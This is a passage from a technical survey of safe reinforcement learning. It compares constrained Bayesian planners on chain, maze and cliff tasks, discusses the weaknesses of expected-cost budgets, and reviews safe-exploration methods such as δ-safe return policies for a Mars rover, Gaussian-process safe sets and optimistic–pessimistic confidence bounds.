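In the maze, a robot collects up to three flags and takes them to a goal, where it earns a reward of 1 per flag and returns to the start. Its costs are the battery costs described earlier, and the charging station is on the starting square. With a cost of 1 unit per action and a discount factor of 0.95, the highest possible total discounted cost is 20.

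The cliff problem has 24 squares. The agent earns 20 for reaching the goal and loses 10 if it falls, and it incurs a cost for being on or near the cliff. One in ten moves goes the wrong way.

Lee and colleagues compared the two algorithms on all three problems, though their maze figures for CBEETLE come from the 2012 experiments. The table gives average discounted totals under the tied prior and computing times in minutes.

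| Problem | Budget | CBEETLE reward | CBEETLE cost | CBEETLE time | CBRL-ALP reward | CBRL-ALP cost | CBRL-ALP time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 100 | 355.85 | 99.64 | 1.2 | 339.77 | 91.26 | 0.1 |
| Chain | 50 | 243.54 | 50.03 | 9.7 | 289.86 | 48.37 | 0.1 |
| Chain | 25 | 218.54 | 25.03 | 34.8 | 235.06 | 23.72 | 0.1 |
| Maze | 18 | 0.93 | 17.96 | 733.1 | 0.96 | 17.92 | 41.0 |
| Cliff | 100 | 121.21 | 91.88 | 173.8 | 166.20 | 64.75 | 1.5 |
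| Cliff | 50 | 52.98 | 44.41 | 180.0 | 160.89 | 44.72 | 1.5 |
| Cliff | 30 | −104.52 | 54.64 | 206.8 | 150.19 | 25.99 | 1.5 |

On the chain, CBEETLE did better when the budget imposed no limit, and CBRL-ALP did better at the tighter budgets. Kim and colleagues give 296.73 as the best possible reward at a budget of 50. CBRL-ALP reached 98 per cent of this and CBEETLE 82 per cent. A tighter budget also slowed CBEETLE but hardly changed the running time of CBRL-ALP. CBEETLE slowed because the limit then affects the choice at more sample points, each of which produces two plans instead of one.

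In the cliff task, CBEETLE spent 54.64 on a budget of 30 and still ended with a large negative reward. It also overspent under the semi prior, at 63.03 on a budget of 50 and 43.09 on a budget of 30. CBRL-ALP stayed within the budget every time. As the budget fell from 100 to 30, its agent switched from the shortest path along the edge to a detour, which cut its cost by 60 per cent and its reward by only 10 per cent.

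The maze shows that a budget can change when an agent explores. Without a binding limit, the robot usually went for the top flag first, then either headed for the goal or picked up the right flag. With a budget of 18, CBEETLE's robot spent several steps at the charging station between the first and second flags. It also often returned to the station before it had any flag, which Kim and colleagues attribute to active exploration while the robot was still very uncertain about the slip probability.

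This is a clear example of cost-sensitive behaviour, but the numbers are weaker evidence of careful planning than they look. A robot could also meet the budget by waiting at the station first and then acting as if there were no limit, because the delay would shrink its discounted reward and cost in the same proportion. CBEETLE's policy for a budget of 20 earned a reward of 1.02 at a cost of 19.04. Waiting slightly more than one step before following that policy would reduce the cost to 18 and the reward to about 0.96, which is higher than CBEETLE's reward for a budget of 18 and equal to CBRL-ALP's.

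The fourth problem, balancing a pole on a cart, has continuous states. Lee and colleagues assumed linear dynamics with unknown coefficients, reduced 10,000 randomly visited states to 256 representative ones, and tested only CBRL-ALP. Calculating the transition probabilities between sampled beliefs took 105 minutes, and solving the linear program took 0.3 minutes. For a budget of 30, the program predicted a cost of 30.00, more than four times what the cart incurred. This overestimate is part of the reason the controller stayed within the budget, but it also meant that the controller let the pole fall to avoid costs the budget allowed.

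### An average over possible worlds

Even an exact solution would guarantee only that the expected cost stays within budget. This expectation averages over everything the agent is unsure of, including which environment it is in, so the agent could still exceed the budget in some environments.

Suppose the rover believes with probability 0.9 that the dark ground is firm. Getting stuck has a cost of 50, the budget is 5 and there is no discounting. Driving straight across has an expected cost of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 50 = 5, so the constraint permits it. If the ground is firm, the actual cost is 0, but if it is soft, the rover is certain to get stuck and incur a cost of 50, ten times the budget.

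The uncertainty is about a single patch of ground, so repeating the crossing does not average out the cost. If a hundred rovers with the same belief set off across it, either all cross or all sink. The expected cost is also only as accurate as the initial belief. If the evidence justified a probability of 0.6 rather than 0.9, the expected cost would be 20.

*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) makes the same point about regret. A guarantee that averages over the prior still allows the algorithm to learn poorly in difficult environments. One response is to plan for a bad world instead of an average one. *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) judges a policy by a quantile of its value over the agent's belief. If the rover applied this idea to cost and had to stay within budget in 95 per cent of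 the worlds it considers possible, it could not cross, because 10 per cent of them have soft ground.

The experiments with CBEETLE and CBRL-ALP don't test this weakness, because each measured the agent's cost in an environment with one fixed slip probability. An operator would also want to know the agent's cost in the least favourable environment its prior allows.

### Overspending after bad news

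A budget that holds on average at the start can also lead to strange decisions later. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover in a cave with two tunnels. Tunnel A offers more reward but has a 50 per cent chance of being rocky, and driving through it would then do 10 units of damage to the wheels. Tunnel B is certainly smooth. The damage budget is 5 units, and the rover's sensor is right 80 per cent of the time.

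If the sensor reports rocks in tunnel A, the probability of rocks rises to 0.8 and the expected damage to 8. The best plan under the constraint still sends the rover into tunnel A, because the constraint applies to the average over both reports. The reports are equally likely, and the expected damage after a favourable one is only 2, so the average is exactly 5, which the budget allows. Half the time, the rover therefore enters tunnel A with an expected damage above the budget, although it could have met the budget by taking tunnel B. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction".

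CBEETLE divides the budget in the same way at each backup. Ho and colleagues attribute the problem to how the constraint is stated rather than to any particular algorithm, and they include the planning methods that CBEETLE and CBRL-ALP build on among those affected. Replanning after the sensor report keeps the rover out of tunnel A but creates another inconsistency. In a simplified version of the example, always taking tunnel A is worth 12 and committing to tunnel B from the start is worth 10. Setting out for tunnel A and then abandoning that plan after a bad sensor report is worth less than 10.

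Ho and colleagues impose the limit again after every possible history. The remaining budget follows the same formula as before, but each outcome must now fit within it separately, so a low-cost outcome can no longer offset a high-cost one. They prove that the best policy can then always be deterministic and that it obeys Bellman's principle of optimality, which ordinary CMDPs violate.

The repeated limit would stop the rover in the cave but not the rover at the edge of the dark ground. The second rover gets no warning before it drives on, so its expected cost is still 5 when it decides. It would need either a stricter limit or a way to test the ground first.

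### How large the approximation error can be

Lee and colleagues prove that slipping to nearby beliefs changes the best achievable reward by at most

γ(τ(1 − γ) + Cmax)Rmax ε / (τ(1 − γ)³),

where Cmax is the largest cost of a single step, and Rmax and the slack τ have the same meaning as in the limit on λ. On the chain with a budget of 50, always choosing action 2 costs nothing, so τ is 50. With γ = 0.99, Rmax = 10 and Cmax = 1, the bound is

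0.99 × 1.5 × 10 × ε / (50 × 0.000001) = 297,000ε.

No policy on the chain can earn more than 10/(1 − 0.99) = 1,000. For the theorem to limit the error to a tenth of that, every updated belief would have to be within about 0.0003 of a sampled one, where distances range from 0 to 2. One more slip moves the belief with counts of 3 and 9 by 0.39. A sample from 50 steps is much too sparse, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for this experiment. The error bound is large mainly because of the factor (1 − γ)³, which gets a thousand times smaller when γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99.

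The theorem also compares only the predicted rewards of the exact and approximate problems. It does not bound the cost the controller incurs when it runs, which is what matters for safety. The case for CBRL-ALP therefore rests on its experiments. The method stayed within its budget on average in every problem, which is encouraging, but the problems were small and the agent knew nearly everything about them in advance.

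### Drawing one world at a time

Later work mostly uses posterior sampling instead of Bayes-optimal planning. The agent samples a single world from its belief and plans for that world. This loses very little when the agent only has to maximize reward. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, in this setting, the average regret of posterior sampling grows at the best possible rate for any prior. When there is also a cost constraint, the agent solves the CMDP for the sampled world with one linear program.

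The sampled world may have no policy within the budget, even if the real world does. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective* (2024) addresses this problem by assuming that some policy has a large safety margin in the real world, so that it stays within the budget despite small errors in the sampled probabilities. The margin it requires shrinks roughly with the sixth root of the number of steps, so halving it takes 64 times as many steps.

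Other methods need a rule for when the sampled problem has no solution. In that case, CMDP-PSRL (Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) ignores the budget and maximises reward. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Provodin, Gajane and colleagues, 2023) has the agent act at random. A later version, *Efficient Exploration in Average-Reward Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Provodin, Kaptein and Pechenizkiy, 2024), sends the agent by the quickest route to the state it has visited least.

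Provodin and colleagues use a two-state example to show why ignoring the budget fails. Each step in the first state brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, while the second state brings neither. One action keeps the agent in the first state, and another moves it to the second with a probability of 0.9, which the agent does not know. The agent always returns from the second state. The lowest possible average cost is 1/1.9, about 0.526, and the budget is 0.5275. Whenever the agent samples a model in which the probability of leaving is noticeably too low, no policy in that model meets the budget. CMDP-PSRL then stays in the first state, so it keeps exceeding the budget and learns nothing about the action that leaves. The version that seeks out neglected states tries that action and learns the probability, and its average cost settles close to the budget.

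Over T steps in an environment with S states, A actions and diameter D, the average regret and overspending of this version are both at most of order D·S·√(A·T), ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound holds only for long runs, and halving the safety margin makes the required length 16 times greater. On three gridworlds, two of them with a Mars rover, the algorithm had less regret than the methods it was compared with. On the rover grids, it overspent about as little as a method that starts with a safe policy.

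All of this requires a finite diameter, which rules out traps. The fallback rule would be dangerous near a trap. When the agent concludes that it may be unable to stay within its budget, the rule sends it to the places it knows least about, such as the dark squares on the rover's grid, regardless of cost.

In *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, Gangrade and Saligrama (2025) study a simpler problem with no changing state, in which the agent also has to learn the constraints. Their method solves a randomly perturbed linear program in each round. It matches the regret and risk of earlier methods with much less computation.

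### When the total violation stays bounded

With the methods above, the total violation of the cost constraint can keep growing, though ever more slowly. In *A Safe Bayesian Learning Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation*, Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2025) prove that for learning in episodes of H steps, their algorithm, Safe-PSRL, keeps the expected total violation below a constant however long it runs. Its regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes. Unlike some other methods, it doesn't need to know a safe policy in advance.

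*Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (2023) had already described the algorithm. At the start of each episode, the agent samples a model of the environment from its posterior. To compensate for errors in the early samples, it tightens the budget by a margin that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the episode number. The agent also keeps a running total of how far its policies have exceeded the tightened budget in the sampled models. With a budget of 5 and a margin of 0.5, a policy with a sampled cost of 7 adds 2.5 to the total, and one with a sampled cost below 4.5 reduces it, though never below zero. The penalty per unit of cost rises with this total. Once the penalty is set, the agent faces an ordinary MDP, so it never has to solve a constrained problem that might have no solution.

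However, "bounded violation" is defined by the sum of cost minus budget over all episodes, so episodes under budget offset those over it. With a budget of 5, ten episodes at a cost of 8 followed by thirty at a cost of 4 count as no violation. The sum is also averaged over the prior, so the rover at the edge of the dark ground could meet the guarantee and still sink. The proof also assumes that every environment the prior allows has a policy with a cost of at most c₀, a known number below the budget. An engineer must already know a good deal about the environment to choose c₀.

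The constant can be very large. Kalagarla and colleagues tested the algorithm on a media-streaming device that chooses between a fast and a slow connection. The device tries to keep its buffer, which holds up to ten packets, from running empty, while using the fast connection for an average of at most five of the ten steps in each episode. They set c₀ to 1. The leading term of the bound is (ĉ − c₀)⁻² × 80H³S²A × (H − ĉ), which comes to about 6 million units for the 11 possible buffer levels and two actions. The experiment ran for 400,000 episodes, over which an agent that used the fast connection on every step would have exceeded the limit by only 2 million.

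In practice the algorithm did far better than this. It broke the limit with a few of its first policies, while the penalty on cost was still rising from zero, and then kept within it in almost every episode. Its regret was much lower than that of DOPE, a method that begins with a known safe policy and here relied on it for a very long time. Kalagarla and colleagues got this result by reducing the tightening to a twentieth of the amount the theorem requires, because the full amount would have made the agent too cautious. The theorem therefore does not cover the version they tested. A few bad episodes at the start are a minor nuisance for a streaming device, but a rover may not survive them.

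### Requiring safety in every sampled world

An agent can also check a policy against many sampled models of its environment. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the agent maximises reward in its average model, but accepts a policy only if the policy's expected cost is below the budget, by a small safety margin, in every sampled model.

This changes the answer for the rover that assigns probability 0.1 to soft ground. If it draws 50 worlds, there is a 99.5 per cent chance that at least one has soft ground. Driving across would cost 50 in that world, so the rover is not allowed to do it. It is still allowed to press a wheel into the ground, which costs 1 in every world. If the ground turns out to be firm, the worlds with soft ground are ruled out and the rover can drive across.

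Vignola and colleagues also replace the usual exploration bonus with a constraint. The agent has to choose policies that visit states where its model is uncertain enough for it to learn something. The constraint has no effect when the most rewarding policy already satisfies it, and the agent stops exploring when no permitted policy would let it learn enough.

In simulations of swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, the method stayed within the budget throughout learning. A version that checked the cost only in the average model exceeded the budget in both tasks. This result is directly relevant to the weakness of CBEETLE and CBRL-ALP because their constraint also uses an average, although they average the cost over possible worlds rather than merging those worlds into a single model.

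The theoretical guarantee holds with high probability for every episode, but it needs strong assumptions. The designer has to know a bound on the initial model's error, and at least one policy has to be safe in every world within that bound. The proof can require a very large number of samples, although far fewer were enough in the experiments. The agent may also never find the best policy, because it can reach only those connected to its initial safe policies through a continuous series of other safe ones. The cost limit still applies to the average over chance events, so an unlucky episode can exceed it. Vignola and colleagues add that their agent learns in separate episodes, which in practice means that someone has to carry the robot back to the start each time.

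## Restricting exploration to behaviour that can be undone

A Mars rover must be able to return to its starting point by itself because nobody is there to carry it back. This requirement can serve as the constraint on exploration, allowing the agent to try anything from which it can probably return. Moldovan and Abbeel compare this with how people learn dangerous skills. A novice flies a model helicopter low enough that it will land safely if shut down, and a skier avoids slopes that lead into a valley without a lift.

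### A minimum chance of getting home

Moldovan and Abbeel's agent leaves a home state s₀ under an outbound policy. At some point it receives a recall signal and switches to a return policy. The outbound policy is *δ-safe* if some return policy satisfies

Pr(the agent reaches s₀ after the recall) ≥ δ.

The designer chooses δ. The probability is averaged over chance events, the agent's belief about the environment and the time of the recall. Every policy satisfies the constraint in an ergodic environment, so the constraint matters only in environments with traps.

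If the rover drives onto dark ground with an estimated 0.9 probability of being firm, its estimated chance of getting home is 0.9. A δ of 0.95 therefore rules out driving straight across, while a δ of 0.9 allows it. Written as a cost constraint, being unable to return has a cost of 1 and the budget is 1 − δ. The designer doesn't have to list hazards such as sand, craters and cliffs, because they all incur this cost by preventing the rover from returning.

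The measure is crude, though, since a rover can satisfy it by returning with two broken wheels but fails it by making a useful one-way trip. Moldovan and Abbeel point out that a designer can add other constraints, such as a deadline for the return. Because the measure averages over recall times, a rover can also pass by delaying a risky crossing. Moldovan and Abbeel assume that the recall comes with probability 1 − γ on each step. With γ = 0.99, a rover that waited 69 steps before crossing would pass at δ = 0.95, because half the time the recall would come before it set off.

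### Three simpler definitions that fail

Giving the agent a list of safe states and actions and forbidding the rest does not always work, because whether a state or action is safe can depend on the whole policy. Moldovan and Abbeel describe an environment in which two policies begin with the same action and pass through the same state. One is safe at a level of 0.8, and the other is certain to end in a state with no exit, so no label for the shared state could be right for both. A crumbling ledge is also hard to label, because one crossing may be an acceptable risk when fifty are not.

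The definition of δ-safety requires a single return policy that works well enough across the agent's whole belief. A way back may exist in every world the agent considers possible, but the agent may not know which way to take. If a rover is at the bottom of a crater with two ramps, one firm and one so soft that the rover would sink, and nothing shows which is which, it has only an even chance of picking the ramp that leads out.

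Planning with the average of the possible worlds fails for a different reason. Suppose a rover's only way out of a hollow is a slope that it can always climb if the ground is firm and never if it is loose, and the ground is firm with probability 0.9. Averaging the two cases gives a model in which each attempt has a 90 per cent chance of working, so in the model a rover that keeps trying is sure to get out eventually. In reality, it has a 10 per cent chance of being stuck there forever.

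### Why the exact problem is intractable

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general. Their proof turns 3SAT, a standard logic puzzle, into an environment. A 3SAT puzzle is a list of clauses, each containing three variables or their negations. A clause is true if at least one of its three parts is true, and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true.

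The way home is like a row of walls, one for each clause, with three gates in each wall. A gate is open if its part of the clause is true. The agent considers every assignment equally likely. It can get home only if every wall has an open gate, so its chance of returning is above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast general method for finding safe policies would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly. A puzzle with 50 variables has about 10¹⁵ assignments to check.

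The difficulty arises because one variable can control gates in many walls. An agent needs such correlations to learn about a piece of ground before driving on it.

### Planning the return before the trip

Since the exact constraint is impractical, Moldovan and Abbeel replace it with a stricter one that is easier to compute. They do plan in the average model, but they add a correction for uncertainty to every step:

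σ(s, a) = Σ E[ min(0, P(s′) − P̄(s′)) ].

The sum is over the possible next states s′. P(s′) is the probability of reaching s′ in one possible world, P̄(s′) is the average of P(s′) over the belief, and E denotes an average over the belief. The correction is zero for transitions the agent knows and negative for those it is uncertain about. They prove that the corrected value is never higher than the true chance of getting home.

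For the doubtful slope, the correction is −2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = −0.18 per attempt. The corrected value v of standing at the bottom satisfies v = −0.18 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × v, so v = 0.8. The true chance of getting out is 0.9, and under the uncorrected average model it is 1. The correction therefore turns a 10 per cent risk into a 20 per cent one. Moldovan and Abbeel likewise found in practice that their correction was about twice as large as necessary.

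The calculation has two steps. The agent first solves an ordinary MDP to find the best return policy, which gives a lower limit v(s) on the chance of getting home from each state. It then solves a CMDP, using the linear program over visits, to find the outbound policy that collects the most reward and exploration bonus subject to

E[ Σ γᵗ ( (1 − γ) v(sₜ) + γ σ(sₜ, aₜ) ) ] ≥ δ.

The factor γᵗ(1 − γ) is the probability that the recall comes at step t. Any method that explores with a bonus, such as R-MAX, can use this constraint. Because the best policy in a CMDP is usually stochastic, the agents sometimes wandered aimlessly. Moldovan and Abbeel fixed this by having the agent take the safest action that the policy might choose.

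The agent makes a new plan after every step and treats its current position as home. This closes the loophole about waiting, since the crossing always stays 69 steps away. But each new plan gets a fresh allowance for risk, so δ limits the risk of a single plan, and the risk over a whole mission can be much higher.

### Exploring a grid and part of Mars

In the first test, every square of a grid has a height from 1 to 5. The agent can drop down any cliff but can climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of neighbouring squares when it reaches a new square. A version of R-MAX that earned a bonus for uncovering squares got stuck before it had seen the whole map. The constrained agent refused a drop when it knew no way back, then made the same drop later, after it had seen a return path. On random grids of up to 40 by 40 squares, the constraint increased the share of the map the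 agent uncovered.

The second test used a height map of a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, divided into 20-metre squares. The simulated rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, limits taken from the design of the Mars Science Laboratory rover. It could therefore drive into craters that it could not leave. Each run lasted 15,000 steps. The table shows how much each run reduced the rover's uncertainty about the terrain, measured as the entropy of its height map.

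| Exploration | Entropy reduction | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| δ = 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| δ = 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| Unrestricted | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The unrestricted rover soon got stuck in a crater and learned less than half as much as the most cautious one. A rover that met the 0.98 limit only in the uncorrected average model did just as badly. No policy could meet a limit of 1.

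The rover learned more with the restriction because a stuck rover learns almost nothing further. An explorer that makes one discovery per step but has a 1 per cent chance per step of getting stuck makes about a hundred discoveries on average, however long the mission lasts. An explorer that makes discoveries at half that rate but never gets stuck makes 7,500 in 15,000 steps.

A perfect planner would not need the constraint for this purpose, since it would foresee that getting stuck ends its exploration. The constraint makes up for a planner that relies on bonuses and an average model. Too much caution also reduces learning, as the rover at 0.70 learned more than four times as much as the one at 0.98. But these figures come from a single area, and a limit of 0.70 allows up to a 30 per cent chance that the rover cannot return, so with worse luck it might have learned as little as the unrestricted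 one.

As with other Bayesian methods, the guarantee is only as reliable as the prior. Moldovan and Abbeel's rover started with orbital measurements accurate to about a quarter of a metre and a reasonable estimate of their error.

### Growing a set of safe states

In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) assume instead that the agent knows exactly where each action leads, but not whether the destination is safe. Each state has a safety value g(s), such as the firmness of the ground, which must not fall below a threshold h. The agent begins in a small set of states it knows are safe and can take noisy measurements of g wherever it goes. A set of safe states is enough here because the result of each action is certain, so crossing a ledge fifty times is no riskier than crossing it once.

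To judge ground that it has not visited, the agent has to assume that g is smooth. It expresses this with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, which gives an estimate μ(s) and a standard deviation sd(s) for every state. The standard deviation is small near places that the agent has measured, and a function called the kernel determines how quickly the influence of a measurement fades with distance. The plausible values of g(s) are then

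μ(s) ± √β × sd(s),

where β sets the level of caution. The agent narrows this range further by discarding any values that its earlier ranges excluded. Call the ends of the result l(s) and u(s). The agent also needs a Lipschitz constant L, the most that g can change per unit of distance. It classes a state s as safe if some state s′ in its existing safe set satisfies

l(s′) − L × distance(s, s′) ≥ h.

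Suppose the rover needs a firmness of at least 2, and firmness changes by at most 1 between neighbouring squares. If it estimates the firmness of its current square at 4.2 to 5.5, every square up to two moves away must have a firmness of at least 2.2, so the rover can classify them as safe without visiting them. Before entering one, it also checks that it can reach the square in one move from its existing set and return to that set through safe squares. This keeps it from entering a hollow that is firm but has no exit.

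The agent takes measurements only in states where they might enlarge the safe set, which Turchetta and colleagues call *expanders*. The rover's own square is an expander because its firmness could be as high as 5.5, so another measurement there might show that squares three moves away are safe as well. The agent picks the expander with the widest range, drives there by the shortest safe path, takes a measurement and updates all its ranges. It stops when no expanders are left or when their ranges are all narrower than a chosen accuracy ε.

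Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent never enters an unsafe state and eventually identifies every state it can safely reach, up to the accuracy ε. Their method also takes less computation than Moldovan and Abbeel's, which solves a large linear program at every step.

### Pessimism about safety, optimism about reward

An agent that maps every safe state may spend a long time exploring states that are of no use to it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) therefore adds a reward function that the agent also has to learn. Its algorithm, SNO-MDP, first expands the safe set in the same way, then stays inside it and plans as if every reward had its highest plausible value. Optimism does little harm at that stage because every state the agent can choose is safe with high probability.

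The agent can also stop expanding the safe set early. To decide when, it computes the best policy assuming that every state that might still turn out to be safe gives its highest plausible reward, while every state already in the safe set gives its lowest. If that policy stays inside the safe set, learning which other states are safe cannot increase the reward.

Wachi and Sui tested this on a 40 by 30 grid of real Martian terrain, where slopes steeper than 25 degrees counted as unsafe. Early stopping raised the reward from 49 to 78 per cent of what an agent with full knowledge earned. A variant that weights each state not known to be safe by its probability of being safe reached 81 per cent but has no guarantee on the reward. Turchetta and colleagues' method, which ignores reward, reached 34 per cent. None of the agents took an unsafe action.

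The safety theorem does not cover these runs, because it requires a value of β that depends on the noise and on how smooth g is, and Wachi and Sui fixed β at 2. By their formula, this puts the lower end of the range 1.4 standard deviations below the estimate. Even if the Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates are accurate, the true value will fall below the range about 8 per cent of the time.

Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, reran SNO-MDP on similar terrain with different settings, and it violated the safety limit once. They do not explain why. Their method replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements, because a Gaussian process's computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. It finished exploring in 0.79 seconds instead of 10.73, with no violations. Averaging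 leaves an error that more measurements cannot remove unless the designer also shrinks the area over which the method averages.

### When the ground is not smooth

The smoothness assumption fails on the rover's grid if bare rock gives way abruptly to soft sand. A rover on the last square of rock, with a lower limit of 4.2, would calculate that the next square has a firmness of at least 3.2. If the true firmness is 0.5, the rover sinks. It could not have predicted this from its data, because every measurement came from rock. A more cautious designer might set L at 3, but then the lower limit for the next square would be 1.2, and the rover could not leave its starting square even on uniformly firm ground.

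Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) prove in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* that an agent would have nowhere new to go without the assumption that similar states behave similarly. Their agent has a model that lists the possible next states for each action. Its *feasible zone* contains the actions after which it can stay within its limits forever, whichever of the listed outcomes occurs. Once the zone is as large as the model allows, it can grow only if the model becomes more precise somewhere outside it. But the agent can collect data only inside the zone, and without the assumption, those data cannot make the model more precise elsewhere.

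An agent in a feasible zone may be unable to return to where it started. A rover trapped in a crater would be in a feasible zone if it could drive safely around the crater floor indefinitely, but it would fail Moldovan and Abbeel's test.

Yang and colleagues' algorithm alternates between finding the largest zone for the current model and using data from that zone to rule out outcomes elsewhere. It stops when neither step changes anything, which they call an equilibrium. The resulting zone can be much smaller than the largest one an agent with full knowledge could use. In simulations, the agent never broke its limits. It found 96 per cent of the largest zone for a unicycle avoiding an obstacle, but only 52 per cent for a pendulum.

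The result was very sensitive to what the agent knew beforehand. In one task, the agent pushed a mass back and forth along a line. L, the limit on how much the next state can change with the present state and action, had a true value of 1.73. With L set at 1.73 or 1.90, the agent found all of the largest zone, but with L at 2.00 it found only about 1 per cent. The drop is probably so sudden because the states lie on a grid, where no two points are between 1.42 and 2 apart. The agent also needed exact knowledge of a small region around the resting position. When Yang and colleagues halved the radius of that region, the agent found less than half a per cent of the largest zone.

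They recommend starting with an overestimate of L and lowering it until the agent makes reasonable progress, but never below the true value. An agent that does not know the true value cannot tell when to stop lowering L, although earlier data can help it estimate that value. The safety guarantee can also fail if the list of possible outcomes leaves out the real one. The analysis allows each run to start in any state, which is impossible for a rover on Mars.

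### Working out what to allow in advance

If the agent knows all the transition probabilities, it can work out what is safe before it starts. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2015) assumes this and has the agent learn the cost of each action. This is the reverse of Lee and colleagues' setting, where the agent knows the costs and learns the transitions. In one example, a robot crosses a room in which a janitor wanders at random. The robot has to keep the probability of a collision below a limit while it learns which floor surfaces use the least fuel.

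Before the robot moves, a solver computes a *permissive strategy*, which allows one or more actions in each state. The robot may choose any of them, because every combination of allowed actions keeps the risk within the limit. It then learns the fuel costs by ordinary reinforcement learning.

Pooling all the safe policies does not always give a safe permissive strategy. Junges and colleagues give an example with a limit of 0.3 on the probability of reaching a bad state, where the agent chooses first between a and b and later between c and d. Choosing a and then c leads to the bad state with probability 0.36, while the other three combinations are safe. Each of the four actions belongs to some safe policy, so pooling the safe policies would also allow a followed by c. A safe strategy has to leave out a or c, which rules out at least one safe policy. The number of such conflicts can grow exponentially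 with the number of states, so listing them all is impractical.

Their method therefore computes one permissive strategy, finds the policy within it with the lowest expected cost, excludes that policy and repeats. It can stop once the cost equals a lower bound on the cost of every policy, safe or not. For the janitor problem, with 625 states, the first strategy contained the best safe policy. For a robot that had to keep in contact with its controller over unreliable channels, the first three strategies gave expected costs of 113.3, 74.9 and 57.3, compared with a best possible cost of 54.5.

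This approach needs no smoothness assumption, but its guarantee fails if the transition probabilities are wrong, and the method does not correct them from experience. The limit (10 per cent in the janitor test) also applies to each run separately, so the risk of a collision builds up over repeated runs.

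## Keeping within the budget in every episode of learning

An agent that does not know the transition probabilities cannot work out beforehand which policies fit its budget. But it can estimate the probabilities as it learns and allow for errors in its estimates. Several algorithms do this and come with a proof that, with high probability, every policy the agent uses during learning has an expected cost within the budget.

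These algorithms learn in episodes of H steps. Each step has an average reward and an average cost between 0 and 1, and costs add up without discounting. The environment resets after the last step. At the start of each episode, the agent picks a policy and follows it to the end.

### Three promises about the budget

The weakest guarantee is that the agent's final policy will be within the budget, which still allows the agent to exceed the budget during learning. Zheng and Ratliff (2020), in *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent without a model of its environment has to learn safety by trial and error, so it may break the constraint early on.

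A second guarantee is that violations average out over the course of learning. Suppose the budget is 10 and the policies in four successive episodes have expected costs of 14, 6, 14 and 6. The signed total of cost minus budget, called the *soft* violation, is 4 − 4 + 4 − 4 = 0, although half the episodes were 40 per cent over budget. Yu, Lee and colleagues note in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) that learning algorithms swing back and forth like this in practice. Safe-PSRL's guarantee of bounded violation also uses a signed total.

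The strictest guarantee is that no episode's policy exceeds the budget, and the example violates this guarantee in its first episode. In *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024) argue that letting safe episodes offset unsafe ones makes no sense for many real harms, since a car that avoids a collision today does not undo the damage from the one it had yesterday.

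The *hard* violation includes only the overspending, so in the example it is 4 + 0 + 4 + 0 = 8. A low hard violation is a stronger result than a low soft violation, but some episodes can still go over budget.

*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) analysed algorithms of both kinds. OptCMDP extends UCRL2, which plans for the most favourable plausible environment, to problems with a budget. Because it is optimistic about cost as well as reward, it exceeds the budget at first, but its hard violation grows only with the square root of the number of episodes. Efroni and colleagues also studied algorithms that adjust a Lagrange multiplier, which need much less computation, but they could bound only the soft violation for these. They believed the gap came from known limits of such optimisation methods rather than a weakness in their proof, and they left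 open whether it could be closed.

### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

To keep every episode within budget, an agent has to treat uncertainty about cost differently from uncertainty about reward. Zheng and Ratliff describe the principle as "optimism in the face of reward uncertainty; pessimism in the face of cost uncertainty".

The agent counts how often it has taken each action in each state at each step of the episode, and puts confidence intervals around the average reward and cost it observed. The half-width of each interval is proportional to 1/√N, where N is that count. For the rover's grid of 15 squares and four actions, with 10,000 episodes of ten steps and a 5 per cent chance that at least one interval is ever wrong, the formula that Yu and colleagues use gives a half-width of 0.45 when N is 100 and 0.045 when N is 10,000. If an action's observed reward and cost both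 average 0.2 when N is 100, the agent plans as if both were 0.65.

The agent must also allow for errors in its estimated transition probabilities. If it underestimates the chance of slipping into a high-cost area, a policy that exceeds the budget may appear to meet it. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy et al., 2021) therefore raises the cost of each action by its transition uncertainty multiplied by H, the most that the rest of an episode could cost. A policy that meets the budget at these inflated costs also meets it in the real environment, as long as the true values lie inside their confidence intervals.

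Pessimism alone would stop learning, because it gives the least familiar actions the highest estimated costs, so the reward bonus has to outweigh it. For the same uncertainty about transitions, DOPE makes the reward bonus H/d times as large as the cost penalty, where H is the number of steps in an episode and d is the baseline policy's safety margin. With ten steps, the factor is 2.5 for a margin of 4 and 20 for a margin of 0.5. Both this factor and Lee and colleagues' upper limit on the Lagrange multiplier convert cost into units of reward. They have the same form, since the limit was the largest possible total reward divided by the slack.

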